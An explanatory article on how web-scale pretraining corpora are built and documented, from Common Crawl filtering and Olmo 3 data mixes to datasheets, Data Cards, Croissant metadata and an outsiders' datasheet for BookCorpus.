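# Dataset documentation for web-scale training corpora and what it can say about hazardous or obscure content

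## How a web-scale training corpus is made and described

Dataset documentation records where a machine-learning dataset came from, how its makers processed it and what they intend it for. The best-known forms are the datasheet, a set of answers to standard questions about a dataset, and the data card, a shorter structured summary for readers with different needs. Both let people judge data they have not inspected themselves.

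The most important dataset for a language model is its pretraining corpus, the large collection of text on which developers first train the model, before any tuning for behaviour. Most of these corpora now come largely from billions of web pages, far more than any team could read, so almost everything anyone knows about their content comes from a description, a sample or a computer program. Some of that content is hazardous, meaning it could help someone cause serious harm, though much of the hazardous text is lawful and scientific. Some is merely obscure, such as a page about a little-known person or a specialist technique.

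During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token, or piece of text, in the corpus. After each batch of predictions, a program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the true continuation a little more likely. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) describes tokens as chunks that may be whole words, parts of words or single characters; a model's vocabulary typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 of them. A document is the text of one web page, PDF or code file. Corpus makers count both tokens and documents. In the data pool for Olmo 3, an openly documented model from the US nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, the average web document is about 840 tokens long.

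### From the crawl to the training mix

The raw material is usually Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that a nonprofit of the same name has collected since 2008. Common Crawl says the archive exceeds ten petabytes. It publishes a new snapshot about once a month, and the October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages. Choices about what to include begin with the crawler, which obeys robots.txt, a file that site owners can use to ask automated visitors to keep out, and prioritizes addresses close to the well-linked core of the web. Snapshots also overlap heavily. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 0.7 billion of that month's 2.14 billion pages came from addresses the crawler had never visited.

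The next step is text extraction. Stored web pages are mostly code, menus and advertising, and keeping only the plain text shrinks the August files from about 85 tebibytes to under 6, both compressed. Common Crawl supplies this plain text, but many builders extract their own from the raw pages. *MoganBert-TR* (2026) did so for its Turkish model because Common Crawl's version contains leftover menus and boilerplate. Extraction can also lose important content. Ordinary tools garble mathematical notation, so the makers of FineMath, a dataset of maths web pages, re-extracted billions of pages with a special tool.

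A small classifier then predicts each document's language, and the builder keeps documents in the languages the model is meant to handle. For Olmo 3 that meant English only, so this step removed pages in any other language, whatever their subject.

Filtering removes documents by rule or by trained classifier. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a corpus that began as 252.6 billion documents from 104 snapshots. The developers removed pages from web addresses on a list of spam and adult sites, then documents that were too short, too long, too full of symbols or too repetitive, and then those with common spam phrases. These steps, along with the language check and some rules about sentences, left 38.8 billion documents, a cut of about 85 percent.

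Deduplication removes repeated text, and the Olmo developers did it in three passes:

- An exact pass compared fingerprints of whole documents and discarded 67 percent of them as identical copies.
- A fuzzy pass found near-copies, such as one article on two sites with different headers, and kept only the most recently crawled version.
- A substring pass cut passages of 500 bytes or more that recurred across the corpus, while preserving at least one occurrence of each.

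That left 9.7 billion documents, or roughly one in twenty-six of those at the start.

The order and strictness of these steps vary widely between corpora, which makes percentages hard to compare. For *CuraWeb*, a corpus from the Chinese company Meituan, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) removed exact duplicates before most of their filtering, which reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. They then removed documents from a list of unwanted sites and tried two sets of quality rules on the remaining 39.1 billion. The conventional rules would have kept 32.6 percent and their own relaxed rules, which also exempt maths, science and code pages, kept 87.3 percent, though either result could accurately be described as "filtered". One reason for the gap is that a conventional rule against pages with too few alphabetic characters, meant to catch garbled text, also removes pages full of formulas.

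The builder then mixes the web text with other sources, which have their own pipelines. For example, the Olmo developers crawled 238 million academic PDFs, converted them to text, removed those that exposed personal information, and ended with 108 million. The Olmo developers did not use the sources in their natural proportions.

| Source in the Olmo 3 corpus | Tokens available | Tokens in the training mix | Share of the mix | Mix tokens per available token |
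|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Code from GitHub | 137 billion | 409 billion | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Maths web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.04% | 0.68 |
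| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 100% | 0.64 |

These shares are mixture proportions produced by weighted sampling. Text with a weight above one is repeated in training, and the average piece of code in this mix appears about three times. To choose the weights, the Olmo developers trained many tiny models, each on a different blend, and scored them on a set of tests. They then fitted a formula that predicts test results from the blend and searched for the blend with the best predicted average. Because the tests favoured science, medicine, maths and code, the chosen blend leans strongly towards technical web pages.

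The developers also weighted pages within the web text. They sorted them into 24 topics, divided each topic into 20 quality tiers, and capped repeats of the best tier at seven. One example curve drops the bottom 40 percent of a topic and includes the top 5 percent seven times. The web row's average of 0.55 therefore covers both documents left out of training and documents used repeatedly.

### How large corpora are now

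In 2019, C4, an early cleaned version of Common Crawl, contained 160 billion tokens. The largest open web corpora are now more than a hundred times that size. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025) introduced a corpus of 24 trillion tokens in 23.6 billion documents. FineWeb, a widely used English corpus from the company Hugging Face, has passed 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). Stricter selection produces smaller corpora, such as CuraWeb, which has 2 trillion tokens. All of these are small compared with the Common Crawl archive they come from, which Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates at hundreds of trillions of words before filtering.

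Companies more often publish the number of tokens a model trained on. Nvidia gives 20 trillion for its largest model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion for a mid-sized one. Training can repeat text, so this number can differ from the size of the corpus and is at most an upper limit on how much distinct text a model trained on. For example, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026), the earlier 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model trained on 4 trillion tokens in a single pass over its corpus, while the 32-billion-parameter version trained on 6 trillion by going through the same corpus one and a half times.

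Nvidia also breaks its total down into 19 categories. The web crawl category made up about 49 percent of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38 percent of the last 5 trillion, or roughly 46 percent overall. It includes synthetic text generated by other models, so some of it may never have appeared on a website.

Figures of this kind are hard to find for the leading closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Barolo notes that such companies usually keep the detailed composition of their training data private, including which corpora they used and how they processed them.

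### Source material, remaining text and what the model learned

People discussing training data can easily confuse what the source material contained, what remained after filtering, deduplication and sampling, and what the model learned from the data.

Finding a page in a Common Crawl snapshot shows only that it was in the source material. Any later step may have removed it, and the Olmo 3 pipeline removed most documents. A developer's report of removing a class of documents describes the text that remains. Neither is enough to establish what the finished model can do.

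Documentation can describe the source material and the remaining text directly, because the makers can record their sources, rules and counts. Readers can only infer from it what a model learns, partly for a technical reason. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on where training data comes from, points out that a model's weights do not link back to the texts that shaped them.

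Factors besides the corpus, including model size and length of training, also affect what a model retains. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), which describes a Chinese model family, reports a significant gap on knowledge tests between the larger and smaller versions and attributes it to the larger one retaining more from pretraining. The smaller Olmo 3 model completed a full pass over its 5.93 trillion tokens, but the developers stopped the larger one at 5.5 trillion, so about 7 percent of the planned tokens went unused.

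The form of the text can matter as much as its subject. Nvidia's researchers generated short factual questions from Wikipedia articles and added them to the final 100 billion tokens of a smaller model's training. The model's score on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose from 40 to 50 percent. Pretraining corpora usually include Wikipedia, so many of those facts were plausibly already in the training text, in a form the model learned from less well.

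A model's knowledge cutoff, the date at which its information ends, can differ between sources in its training corpus. The web pages for Olmo 3 run to the end of December 2024, but its research papers in LaTeX run only to April 2023 and its Wikipedia text to March 2023. An event from mid-2023 could appear in the corpus's news pages but not in its Wikipedia text.

### Describing a dataset and giving access to it

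Readers of a dataset's description have to trust it or find another way to check it. Access to the dataset lets them examine the data themselves, and different levels of access suit different kinds of checks.

The narrowest tool is a membership lookup, which reports whether a given item is in the dataset. Common Crawl has something close to this in its URL index, which *Common Crawl × Hugging Face Storage Buckets* demonstrates on a recent snapshot. The index has one row for each crawled page, with the site, the language, whether the crawler fetched it successfully and a pointer to the stored copy. Anyone can search it from a laptop. But it can't search the text of the pages, and it doesn't cover the filtered corpora that other people build from the crawl.

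A sample is a portion of the documents, ideally picked at random. *Auditing Chinese Web-scale Corpora via Sampled BPE Token Statistics* (2026) uses 1 percent samples to compare the Chinese text of Common Crawl from year to year. Samples of this size work well for common content, but a document that occurs once in the corpus has a 1 percent chance of being included.

The full data allows any check in principle, but its size limits what people can check in practice. Reading the Olmo 3 mix at five tokens a second without a break would take about 37,000 years, so people search it with programs. Labels make searching easier. The company Essential AI used a small model to tag every document in Essential-Web by subject, type of page, difficulty and quality, so a short query can retrieve all the pages labelled as algebra, for example. Searches by label will miss pages that the model mislabelled.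 Even a full release can differ slightly from the data used in training. The training mixes that the Olmo developers published are reconstructions of what their runs sampled, not the original stream.

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, whether or not its training data is public. Essential AI's researchers observe that the makers of open-weight models rarely disclose what their datasets contain. The Olmo developers publish their data as well, but few other projects do.

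### Why anyone would want to know

Developers have practical reasons to know what hazardous material a corpus contains. They can remove a passage before training only if they know it is there or have a filter that catches it without their having seen it. Hohensinner and colleagues find no general method yet for erasing particular data from a trained model. They suggest that records of where data came from could help a developer trace harmful output to its source. Knowing what a corpus contains could also help developers decide which subjects need the most testing before release.

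Regulators have less access to the data and will often have only a company's documents to work from. They may need to judge the company's claim that it excluded certain material, or handle a complaint from someone whose private details were on a crawled page. European privacy law already gives that person a right to be forgotten.

People whose private details appear in a corpus would like them removed. But a historian or an engineer in a small specialty may want obscure content kept, because models tend to be unreliable on subjects that their training text barely covers. Li and colleagues built CuraWeb partly because they thought highly selective filters were removing such rare knowledge.

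## The documentation frameworks and the datasets they were designed for

The best-known frameworks for describing datasets date from 2018, a year before C4, and their original examples covered face photographs, film reviews and records of payments to doctors. Most of the questions in these frameworks still make sense for a web-scale corpus, but its makers know enough to answer far fewer of them.

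### Datasheets

In the electronics industry every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, proposed the same for data. They circulated a draft in March 2018 and spent about two years revising it with researchers, lawyers and product teams at two large US technology companies. The journal version by Gebru and colleagues appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in 2021. There are 50 questions in seven groups, leaving out the "Any other comments?" that closes each group:

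- Motivation (3 questions): why the dataset exists, who made it and who paid.
- Composition (15): what a single item is, how many there are, whether they are a sample of something larger, and what errors, confidential material or personal details they contain.
- Collection (11): how the makers acquired the data, over what period, and whether the people in it knew and agreed.
- Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling (3): what the makers did to the raw data, and whether they kept a raw copy and published their software.
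- Uses (5): what people have done with the dataset and what nobody should do with it.
- Distribution (6): who will receive it, under what licence and with what legal restrictions.
- Maintenance (7): who looks after it, how they will correct it and what happens to old versions.

Each question assumes something about the person answering. For example, an author can answer "Are there any errors, sources of noise, or redundancies in the dataset?", from the composition group, only after deciding what counts as an error and looking for errors. With film reviews labelled as positive or negative, the author can relabel a few hundred and count the disagreements. Pretraining text has no labels, so the dataset's author has to decide whether false statements on web pages count as errors or only garbled text does.

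Gebru and colleagues also ask whether the dataset contains anything that, "if viewed directly", might offend people or cause anxiety. Answering this requires someone who has viewed the data or has a program whose judgement they trust. The questions about collection include "Did the individuals in question consent to the collection and use of their data?" To answer that, the person documenting the dataset must know who those individuals are, or at least how the collectors dealt with them. Gebru and colleagues count any text written by people as data about people, so the question applies to almost every page of a web crawl.

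"Datasheets for Datasets" allows for unanswered questions, advising dataset creators to answer as many as possible and not to abandon the exercise because some have no answer. Its example datasheet covers a collection of film reviews that other researchers published in 2004. The collection was chosen partly because its creators had documented it so well, yet some answers are still marked as unknown. The paper acknowledges that its questions may not suit datasets that change often, and it recommends a new datasheet with each version for those that change only occasionally.

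*Datasheets for Datasets* advises against automating datasheets. Its main aim for dataset creators is to make them think about what they are doing, and automation would defeat that aim. The recommendation to write datasheets has lasted, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) would require one for every training dataset an organisation adds to its registry.

### Statements, labels, cards and metadata

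Data statements are the equivalent for language data. *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed them because developers were using text from some populations to build technology for others. A data statement therefore describes whose language the dataset contains, including the dialect, and who annotated it. McMillan-Major and Bender (2024) explain each of the 17 elements in the third and current version in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements*.

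Some of their advice suits web corpora well. They say that anyone who cuts a dataset out of a larger collection should list the topics, keywords or filters used and give the reason for each. They suggest the reasons matter most when a dataset is too large to inspect by hand. Their advice on sources is less helpful for a long chain of derivative datasets. If someone builds dataset B from A and then C from B, they say the statement for C should refer only to B. A reader who wants to know about A has to trace the documents back one at a time, and some may not exist. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute reports a similar difficulty among practitioners, who often build a dataset by merging parts of others and are then unsure which datasets to document.

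The Dataset Nutrition Label is named after the nutrition labels on food. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) introduced a prototype with seven modules and applied it to Dollars for Docs, a dataset of payments to doctors compiled by the news organisation ProPublica. In the second generation, the reader first picks a use for the dataset and then sees the information relevant to that use. *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (2022) presents this as a way to reduce harm from automated decisions. The Data Nutrition Project, which makes the label, announced on a Consumer Reports site that a third generation was planned for early 2023.

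Google's version is the Data Card. In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) worked with 12 teams at their company to write 22 cards, then turned the recurring questions into a template with 31 themes. Each theme has questions at three levels of detail. For sensitive personal attributes, for example, the card writer first answers whether the dataset contains any, then whether its makers collected each one deliberately, and finally why they included it. Software can often answer the middle-level questions, sometimes more accurately than people can. The last level needs someone who was there when the team made the decision, and card writers found those questions the hardest.

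The same project found that card authors tended to copy the finished card of a similar dataset and edit it, which passed errors from one card to the next. They also wrote "N/A" when they were unsure of an answer, so a reader can't tell whether the question doesn't apply, the company is withholding the answer or nobody knows it. Readers in the company's own studies said that knowing what was unknown mattered to them as much as the known facts. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend stating explicitly when information is missing.

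On Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, a dataset card is the README file shown on a dataset's main page. Hugging Face's *Dataset Cards* suggests discussing potential biases and describes an optional block at the top of the file for the licence, language and size, which users can filter by when searching. Authors can otherwise write as much or as little as they like.

Croissant is a machine-readable metadata format maintained by the MLCommons consortium, which wants search engines to find datasets and training software to load them without custom code. *Croissant* (2024) defined four layers, running from general information such as the name and version to the meaning of individual fields for machine learning. MLCommons published the latest version, 1.1, in January 2026 as the *Croissant Format Specification* (2026). Its additions include a way to record a dataset's sources,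 how it was processed and who was responsible. According to MLCommons (2026), 700,000 datasets now carry Croissant metadata, and Common Crawl has adopted the new version.

A Croissant file can include checksums, which let users confirm that they have the exact file the metadata describes. It can also mark a dataset as one that keeps growing, a case that Gebru and colleagues found awkward. But the required fields are mostly the name, description, licence, creator, date and location of the files, so a Croissant file for a corpus of several trillion tokens could satisfy them with a single sentence about its content.

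Much of this is mechanical, so software can produce it. *Croissant Baker* (2026) introduced a tool that generates the metadata, partly for medical data that its holders are not allowed to upload. The tool includes responsible-AI information only if a user supplies it.

| Framework | Latest version | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheets | 2021 journal version | Reflection by creators, informed choice by users |
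| Data statements | Version 3, 2024 | Whose language the data represents |
| Dataset Nutrition Label | Third generation, planned for 2023 | Fitness for a particular use |
| Data Cards | 2022 template | Decisions by readers with different expertise |
| Hugging Face dataset cards | Current site documentation | Search, bias and responsible use |
| Croissant | 1.1, January 2026 | Finding and loading data, origins, permissions |

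### The same questions for a labelled dataset and a web crawl

One of the Google datasets, made to study fairness in computer vision, is a good comparison with a crawl. Its makers took 30,000 photographs from Open Images, a large public collection, and had people label 100,000 outlined regions with the apparent gender presentation and age range of the person shown. The table gives plausible answers to shortened versions of three of the composition questions, for this dataset and for Common Crawl's October 2026 snapshot.

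| Question | Labelled photographs | October 2026 snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| How many items are there? | 100,000 labelled regions in 30,000 photographs | 2.16 billion pages |
| Is it a sample, and is it representative? | A sample of Open Images, which the makers can compare it with | A sample of the web that favours well-linked sites and omits those that refuse the crawler; nobody has the whole web to compare it with |
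| Could any of it offend or cause anxiety? | Whatever the labellers noticed, since a person looked at every region | Yes, certainly; how much and of what kinds is an estimate |

Computers can count accurately, so the first answer is reliable for both datasets. The crawl's figure is still less informative than it looks, because many pages are exact copies of others, as the Olmo developers found.

The second answer is partly a guess for the crawl. Its makers designed the crawler, so they know in which direction the sample is skewed, but they cannot measure by how much.

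The third is mostly a guess. Suppose the author reads 10,000 random pages and finds none of some rare and unpleasant kind. A standard rule of thumb puts the upper limit on the share of such pages, at 95 percent confidence, at three divided by the sample size, or 0.03 percent. In a snapshot of 2.16 billion pages, that still allows for about 650,000 such pages. A classifier could scan every page, but the datasheet would then report the classifier's output, and the author would also have to estimate its errors.

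Small datasets can also be hard to interpret. In the photograph set, nearly 40 percent of the age labels were "unknown", and the company's internal reviewers could not tell whether that was acceptable. They asked, and learned that high shares of unknowns are fairly typical for this kind of problem. The labellers and dataset authors were colleagues they could email. The people who know most about a page in a web crawl are the ones who wrote it, and there are far too many of them to ask.

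### Should a dataset be only as large as its makers can document?

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* that developers should respond by collecting less data. Bender had co-created data statements, Gebru had led the work on datasheets, and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major later co-wrote the current guide to data statements.

They argue that the views of people who already dominate become more prominent at each step between getting online and filtering the data. Internet access is uneven, harassment drives some groups off popular sites, crawlers favour pages with many links, and filters then remove more. For example, the developers of the early language model GPT-2 gathered its training text by following links from Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 percent of Reddit's US users were men. Models trained on such text then pick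 up its slant.

Bender and colleagues doubt that testing the finished model is enough to catch the problem, because the tests depend on biased automatic scoring tools and the testers must know in advance which groups to check. Although they don't discuss hazardous knowledge, a similar worry applies to it, since testers can only probe for subjects that occur to them.

Bender and colleagues want training data documented so that someone can be held accountable for it. They warn of documentation debt, a term they take from software, in which a developer's datasets are both undocumented and too large to document afterwards. They recommend that developers budget for documentation from the start and "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget".

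This limit is very tight if "thoroughly" means that a person has read the text. A team of 100 people, each reading 150 average web documents a day for 250 days a year, would read 3.75 million documents a year, or about 3.2 billion tokens. At four characters per token, that is roughly 13 gigabytes of text, less than the 16 gigabytes used to train BERT, a 2019 Google language model whose training set is among the smallest that Bender and colleagues list. The same team would need about 2,600 years to read the 9.7 billion web documents that remained in the Olmo 3 pool after deduplication.

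If counts, topic labels and a list of processing steps count as thorough documentation, there is hardly any limit to the size of corpus that can be documented. The Olmo developers supplied those for a corpus of trillions of tokens. Much of the disagreement about size is over whether this kind of documentation is thorough enough. Statistical documentation scales easily because nobody has to read the text, and for the same reason it contains little about any particular document.

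The most common objection to the proposal is that models improve when trained on more text. Bender and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They describe how ELMo, a model pretrained on plain text, could learn to identify who did what to whom in a sentence from 1 percent of the labelled examples and do as well as an ordinary model trained on 10 percent. They also note that later models kept improving with more text, and they expected corpora to grow for as long as that continued.

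Training sets did keep growing. The largest in their table is 745 gigabytes, while Hohensinner and colleagues put FineWeb, at 15 trillion tokens, at 44 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Models trained on corpora of this size are far more capable than anything available in 2021. Parameters and computing power also grew, so the extra text doesn't explain all of the gain, but a developer who had used only as much text as a team could read would have fallen far behind. That is a strong reason to expect that no company will adopt the limit voluntarily. It doesn't answer the complaint that nobody knows what is in the text, and not knowing is arguably more serious now that models are more capable.

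Another possible reply is that publishing the data can stand in for describing it. This is persuasive for questions about hazardous or obscure content, because someone who wants to know whether a corpus contains a certain rare document would do better with a searchable copy than with even a careful datasheet. Outsiders can also look for things the makers never thought to mention.

Yet a published corpus lacks some of the information in a good description. Pushkarna and colleagues designed Data Cards to emphasise information that "cannot be inferred from the dataset directly", such as the makers' intentions and the reasons for their choices. Readers also can't see the pages a filter removed unless the makers kept and released the raw data, and Gebru and colleagues ask whether they did. Pushkarna and colleagues also caution that too much transparency can leave an AI system open to hostile users.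 Some developers keep their data secret for commercial reasons, so a description may be the most that outsiders can get for their models.

### The harms the frameworks were meant to address

None of the 50 datasheet questions, the 31 Data Card themes or the 17 elements of a data statement directly addresses whether a dataset contains text that could help someone cause serious harm. The frameworks were designed for other concerns. Gebru and colleagues open with the use of machine learning in criminal justice, hiring, infrastructure and finance, where a badly matched or biased dataset could have severe consequences. Bender and Friedman wanted to reduce bias and improve the science. The Nutrition Label's makers were concerned with automated decisions, and Hugging Face wants users to know about bias.

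An author can therefore complete every section of a datasheet carefully and honestly, and meet the framework's own standard, without mentioning hazardous knowledge. Readers should not infer from the omission that the dataset contains such knowledge or that it doesn't.

*Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) reports that the existing datasheet questions cover some aspects of security and proposes extending them to cover more. But a dataset can be secure, with every file intact and every change logged, and still contain a lot of dangerous information.

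Gebru and colleagues come closest to addressing hazardous content when they ask whether export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technical knowledge to other countries, or similar rules "apply to the dataset or to individual instances". An author could review a few thousand engineering documents with a lawyer, but for a crawl of two billion pages, the author would first have to find the pages that the rules might cover.

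## A datasheet written by outsiders: BookCorpus

Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets for a dataset's own makers to fill in. If the makers haven't done so, outsiders can try to write one later from whatever files and papers they can find. Bandy and Vincent's 2021 paper, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning*, does this for BookCorpus, a collection of self-published e-books that Google used to train BERT and OpenAI used to train its first GPT model.

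Zhu, Kiros and colleagues (2015) collected BookCorpus for *Aligning Books and Movies*, in which they matched film scenes with the corresponding passages in books. They needed a lot of prose to train the part of their system that compares sentences. Their one-paragraph description says the collection held 11,038 free books from the web by "yet unpublished authors", in 16 genres, including 2,865 romance books. They included only books of more than 20,000 words to avoid short stories. A small table gives the numbers of books, sentences (74,004,228), words (984,846,357) and distinct words, and the mean and median sentence length. The paper doesn't name the site that the books came from.

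That may have been enough for a project about films. But by April 2021 more than thirty influential language models had been trained on BookCorpus, and Bandy and Vincent write that the models' developers often reported only the dataset's number of books and tokens or its size on disk.

### Getting hold of the files

By then the makers had stopped distributing the data. Their web page advised visitors to collect their own version from Smashwords, a site where authors publish and sell e-books. Bandy and Vincent downloaded the original files anyway, through a security vulnerability in the makers' website, and told the makers about it.

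They compared three versions:

- The original files, which contain the text twice: once as two large files with a sentence on each line, and once as separate books in folders by genre.
- BookCorpusOpen, a new collection of free Smashwords books that Shawn Presser put together in 2020.
- Smashwords21, their own 2021 record of all the books listed on Smashwords, which gave them something to compare the other two with.

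Bandy and Vincent could not confirm that the files they downloaded were the ones Google and others had used for training. However, the sentence files contain exactly as many sentences and words as Zhu and colleagues reported in 2015.

### What counting turned up

The figure of 11,038 is a count of files, and only 7,185 of them are different books because 2,930 titles occur more than once. Most of those titles (2,101) appear twice, and six appear five times. Bandy and Vincent found the duplicates by looking for identical file names and then comparing the files with a standard program. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for BookCorpus*, which reproduces this part of their work, lists the only five titles whose copies differed. Bandy and Vincent inspected those by hand, and in one case the second copy stopped after 28 words. The count of 7,185 is an upper limit, since a book saved under two names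 would count as two.

All five of those titles were in more than one genre folder. The other duplicates probably arose the same way, with books that had two genre labels on Smashwords ending up in both folders.

*Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*, the 2018 paper on the first GPT model, had already given a better count for BookCorpus of over 7,000 unique books. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues may have removed the duplicates themselves. They also wrongly repeat that the books are unpublished, though their writers had published them on Smashwords.

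The minimum length was not reliable either. Among the separate book files, 98 are empty and 655 have fewer than 20,000 words, including 291 with fewer than 10,000. Many of these short files are probably fragments of longer books.

The two copies of the text also differ in size. In the preprint of the datasheet, *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research* (2021), the sentence files have 984,846,357 words and the book files have 811,601,031, a gap of about 173 million. The 655 short files can't explain all of this, since books in the corpus average about 89,000 words and even 655 empty files would account for only about 58 million. Bandy and Vincent also noticed that some of the text splits contractions such as "don't" into two words, which may add to the gap if only the sentence files do this.

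The smaller total may explain why BERT's developers reported only 800 million words for BookCorpus. *On the comparability of Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) attributes the low figure to preprocessing. The word count of the book files is much closer to 800 million than that of the sentence files, so Google may have trained on the book files, although no one seems to have confirmed it.

Bandy and Vincent report that romance makes up 26.1 percent of BookCorpus, a considerably larger share than in BookCorpusOpen. The counts in the 2015 paragraph give almost the same share, since 2,865 is 26.0 percent of 11,038. But both figures count files rather than distinct books. A folder can't hold two files with the same name, so each file in the romance folder should be a different title. That makes about 2,880 romance titles out of 7,185 books, or 40 percent, though many of the romance titles also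 have another genre label.

Many of the books contain licence statements. One sentence, which forbids redistribution "for commercial or non-commercial purposes", occurs 111 times, a similar one occurs 109 times, and there are hundreds more. Bandy and Vincent conclude that, on a plain reading, distributing BookCorpus broke the terms of many of its books. They leave copyright experts to decide whether it was illegal, and they acknowledge that their own analysis broke the same terms. They also matched 2,680 of the titles to Smashwords records and found that 323 of them were no longer free. Buying those would have cost $930.18 in April 2021.

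Counts like these are the most dependable part of a datasheet by outsiders, because anyone with the files can repeat them. Counting corrected the number of books, the minimum length and the impression that a book offered at no charge may be freely copied. Software can do the same counting on much larger corpora, but checking the odd cases by hand was practical only because there were five. The datasheet also depended on a security hole. If the makers had secured their server, Bandy and Vincent would have had little to work with beyond a paragraph, a table and other people's copies.

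### Questions that counting could not answer

Bandy and Vincent went through every question in the template and added some of their own. The table gives a selection, with shortened questions.

| Question | Their answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| How many books are there? | 7,185 different ones | Counting |
| Is anything missing from individual books? | Yes, some files are empty or cut short | Counting |
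| How did the makers choose the books? | Free on Smashwords and over 20,000 words | Inference from the 2015 paper and the site's search filter |
| How did they collect the text? | With scraping software | Inference from later programs that do the same job |
| How many people wrote the books? | About 3,490 | Inference from the 2021 listing |
| Did they clean the text? | Likely yes | Inference from traces in the files |
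| Did anyone carry out an ethical review? | Likely no | The 2015 paper doesn't mention one |
| Who collected the books, and what were they paid? | Unknown | None |
| When did they collect them? | Unknown, but well before December 2015 | Date of the conference paper |
| Did they keep the raw data? | Unknown | None |
| Which religious viewpoints do the books express? | Impossible to answer from the original files | None |

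Most of the unanswered questions are about what Zhu and colleagues did when they made BookCorpus. They could presumably supply the answers in a few minutes, but more analysis of the files probably wouldn't help. Google's researchers found this kind of knowledge the hardest to collect for Data Cards, even from colleagues.

Nobody had recorded whether the books' authors consented to their use, but Bandy and Vincent answer the question about consent with a firm "no". They drew on the licence statements and a 2016 article in *The Guardian* by Richard Lea, who had asked some of the authors. One told Lea that the idea of a machine reading the book had never come up. An outsider could find those authors because each book has a name on it, which is much rarer for pages in a web crawl.

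Bandy and Vincent overestimate the number of authors. In the 2021 listing, 29,272 authors had contributed 65,556 free books, or 0.447 authors per book. At that ratio, 7,185 books would have about 3,208 authors. Bandy and Vincent report 3,490 because they multiplied by 7,815, swapping two digits, although the same sentence gives the correct number of books. The version published at the NeurIPS conference later in 2021 still has this error, though it corrects others. For example, the preprint gives both 406 and 438 as the number of books that had stopped being free, and the published version gives 323 throughout.

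The choice of ratio affects the estimate more than the swapped digits do. Smashwords' totals for 2014, which include paid books, were 336,400 books by 101,300 authors, or 0.301 authors per book. That ratio would give only about 2,160 authors for BookCorpus. Neither ratio comes from the corpus, so the real number of authors could be well outside this range.

### What the datasheet contains about problematic text

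Bandy and Vincent searched the text for offensive language using a common blocklist of obscene words. At least one of the words appeared in 984,028 sentences, about 1.3 percent of the total. Without repeats, there were 537,878 such sentences. The researchers then read a random sample, which ranged from mild swearing to pornographic dialogue and slurs. They don't give the proportions, so a reader can't tell whether most of the flagged sentences are harmless.

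Their other remarks on content are more tentative. They mention one romance novel with a notice restricting it to adults, and suggest from its tags on Smashwords that books like it could teach a model gender stereotypes. They found that Smashwords overrepresents books about Christianity and BookCorpusOpen overrepresents books about Islam, but the original BookCorpus files have no religion labels. In the other two collections, the labels record a book's subject, not its author's beliefs. The top 10 percent of authors wrote 59 percent of the words among the free books in the 2021 listing, but BookCorpus may or may not be as lopsided. Bandy and Vincent acknowledge these limits and list all three topics as future work.

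They didn't search for text that could help someone cause serious harm. They answer the template's question about export controls with "Likely no, notwithstanding the aforementioned copyright restrictions", and they don't describe any check behind this. The answer is a reasonable guess for a collection with so much romance and fantasy.

### Copies of the datasheet and copies of the corpus

Two years after the datasheet appeared, *Subspace Chronicles* (2023) still says BookCorpus reportedly has around 11,000 books, some in the public domain. Its experiments used the Hugging Face copy, whose card was slow to change. Yalagach, in *Updating the dataset structure and considerations for using the data*, proposed adding the findings about duplicates and licences. Until then, the card's sections on bias and limitations had only the placeholder "More Information Needed". Going by the file history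 of Hugging Face's *bookcorpus* repository, another contributor updated the section on the dataset's origins around spring 2024.

The findings are now on the Hugging Face page where people download the data, which has shown 6,718 downloads in a single month. The volunteers copied them from the preprint, so the page still gives 438 as the number of books that are no longer free, and its link to software for collecting the books leads instead to code for classifying small images. The page also warns of empty and short files, but Bandy and Vincent counted those in the separate book files, and the Hugging Face copy has the sentence version.

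The card also drops some of the published datasheet's caution. The published answer on export controls is "likely no", but the card states that no export controls apply. The card describes an ethical review as unlikely in one place and rules it out in another. Someone who reads only the card could easily mistake these answers for the results of an investigation.

Meanwhile the name "BookCorpus" had come to cover several different collections. After the makers withdrew the original, researchers who wanted to reproduce BERT had to improvise:

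- The team behind *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) crawled its own version.
- For *Towards Fully Bilingual Deep Language Modeling* (2020), researchers rebuilt an approximation from a list of web addresses, then removed duplicates and any text that wasn't in English.
- *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers* (2021) cites Bandy and Vincent for the fact that the corpus is no longer public. Its researchers needed exact word counts, so they trained their copy of BERT on Wikipedia alone.
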